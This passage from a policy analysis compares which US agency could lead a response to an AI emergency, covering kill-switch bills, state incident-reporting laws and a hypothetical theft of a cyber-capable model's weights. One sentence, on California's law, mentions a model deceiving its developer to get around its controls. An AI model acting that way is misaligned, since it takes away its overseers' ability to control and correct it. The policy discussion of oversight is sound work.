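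Voluntary accords have no such limits, because a company can promise anything. When the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and the companies' accord on September 29, Vice President Vance praised working with the industry rather than regulating it, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic's promises in June were fairly specific, including early access for government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and a team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock. A company that breaks such a promise faces no penalty under the accord, although the trade commission could treat a broken public promise as deception. By mid-October, the White House had not published its framework for sharing unreleased models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders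 could not tell which models it covered.

Congress could replace this patchwork. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill, would let the homeland security secretary halt a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let only the commerce secretary issue such orders, so Congress would need to reconcile the two bills, or one secretary might tell a company that the other's order was void. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress.

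### Where incident reports go

These powers are of no use until an official learns that something is wrong. Only state laws require companies to report AI incidents, and the reports go to state bodies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as a police force. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit, takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's office may share what it learns with the federal government but is not required to.

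The definitions leave a bigger gap than the deadlines. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A company whose best model is stolen may therefore owe the state no report until somebody uses the copy to hurt people. A sudden jump in ability would not count either, unless the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls.

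Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, also introduced a federal AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also bring reports to the federal government, and would override some state laws. For now, a federal lead depends on Michael's planned reporting system and on what companies choose to report. Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" without naming an office. Over ten weeks in the spring and early summer, it dealt with the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies.

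### What the health department's powers were worth

The health department had a great deal of power over companies in 2020, and its experience is a warning against expecting too much from such power. On March 14, the CDC ordered cruise ships to stop carrying passengers, which shut down an entire industry. On March 18, President Trump signed an order giving the health secretary the Defense Production Act's powers over medical supplies, and the same day he told FEMA that it would lead the response.

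The department gained one of the strongest powers in federal law over private companies and lost the lead within hours. It lacked authority over other departments, and no power over cruise lines or mask makers could supply that. Even if Congress let a lead agency halt any AI model in the country, the agency could still lose the lead the first time it needed the Pentagon's cooperation.

However, power over companies matters more at the start of an AI emergency, when the dangerous model may still be on one company's computers.

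### A Friday night

Suppose that on a Friday night in December 2026, an American company reports that one of its unreleased models can find serious flaws in widely used software, and that somebody may have copied the model's weights. No one has been harmed yet, and the company wants help. Each kind of lead has its current powers, except the new body, which is fully staffed and has the powers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

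In the first hour the company has to preserve its access logs, cut the model off from outside networks and work out which version the thief could have reached, all of which it can do without the government. The lead's job is to answer the phone and ask the right questions. The White House Situation Room has a duty officer at all hours who could reach Jay Clayton, the task force's leader, within minutes but would know nothing about the model. A call to CAISI would probably go to the mobile phone of a tester who knew the company's earlier models. CISA's duty officer would recognize a break-in and probably treat it as an ordinary one. The new body would already receive incident reports from the company, so its staff would know whom to call.

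If each kind of emergency has its own lead, a company has to categorize the emergency before it knows whom to call. It would call the FBI about theft, and CISA or the clearinghouse that the Treasury helped set up about software flaws. Whichever it calls, Mengesha expects the important conversations in a crisis to take place for the first time, or without the participants knowing how the others are reasoning.

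On Saturday the lead must decide whether the company should keep running its own copy of the model. Stopping it may be a mistake, because a thief with a complete copy can start looking for flaws at once, and the company's copy may be the quickest way to find them first. A careful lead might have the company run its copy in isolation, only to look for those flaws.

If the White House led, Clayton could settle that question and decide when to warn software makers, once the NSA or CAISI had repeated the company's tests and the FBI had read the logs. If the company hesitated, he could ask the commerce secretary for a letter like the one in June. But the letter would bar foreign researchers from the model when the company most needed them.

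If the company let CAISI's testers in, CAISI would give the best quick opinion on what the model can do. But the NSA holds the classified tests of cyber abilities, and CAISI would spend much of Saturday passing requests up through the Commerce Department.

CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect vulnerable software the same day. It normally publishes such orders, though, and naming a product that has no patch would help attackers find targets. The NSA could protect military networks more quietly, but without warning hospitals and banks.

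The new body is the only candidate that could require anything of the company. Under the July text, the commerce secretary would sign the order, which would ideally limit the model to looking for flaws. The body would have to ask the FBI, the NSA and CISA for help pursuing the thief and getting the flaws patched.

Separate leads would probably handle the theft itself most smoothly on Saturday, because the three agencies named in the 2016 directive on cyberattacks could all start at once. But none of them would be in charge of the decision about the company's copy.

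Suppose that by Wednesday somebody is running the stolen copy on servers in a country that refuses to help, and software makers have fixed only half the flaws. Wasil and colleagues warned that the government has much less room to respond once the weights are stolen. Cyber Command might have to act against the foreign servers. The Treasury could sanction whoever rents them out. If a copy turned up on American computers, the FBI could ask a judge for permission to remove it, as it did in 2021, when it deleted hackers' code from hundreds of servers running Microsoft email software without telling the owners beforehand.

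The White House would be at its strongest here because it can bring those departments together, though perhaps slowly. The June order arrived on a Friday, and at the talks the following Monday the commerce secretary dialed in from a summit in France and the national cyber director was absent, according to The Deep Dive. Even as the named lead, CAISI would by now be only an adviser. CISA could press infrastructure operators to install patches but could not make them. The new body's powers would no longer apply, because the danger would have spread beyond the company, and the company's lawyers might be contesting the order in court. With separate leads, the theft the FBI was leading on would have become a national cyberattack, and somebody would have to decide whether to hand the case to another agency. California's 15-day clock would still be running, if it had started.

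| Lead | Who takes the call | What it can order itself | Whom it must ask | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Situation Room, then Clayton | Nothing by law, though departments usually comply | Commerce for a letter, the NSA and CAISI for a judgment, the FBI for evidence | Saturday, waiting for facts |
| CAISI | A tester who knows the company | Nothing | The company for access, and other agencies for almost everything else | Friday night if nobody answers, then Saturday, when it has to get others to act |
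| Existing security agency (CISA or the NSA) | A duty officer | Civilian agencies (CISA) or military and classified networks (NSA) | The company for the list of flaws, Commerce for a letter | Saturday, over whether to reveal flaws that have no patch |
| New body | Its own duty officer | The company, through the commerce secretary | The FBI, NSA, CISA and Cyber Command | Wednesday, when the copy is running abroad |
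| Separate lead for each kind | The FBI, CISA or the Treasury, depending on the category | Civilian agencies, if CISA leads | One another, and the president on the company's copy | Saturday over the copy, Wednesday over the handover |

This assumes the company wants help. If it insisted that nothing had been stolen and kept the model running, only the new body could legally make it stop. The other leads would have to rely on pressure. That worked in June, when Anthropic disabled its models within hours even though it thought the government was wrong, but Anthropic had a very large business to protect. A young company with no products on sale and no federal contracts would have less to lose, and an export letter would not stop its American staff from running the model.
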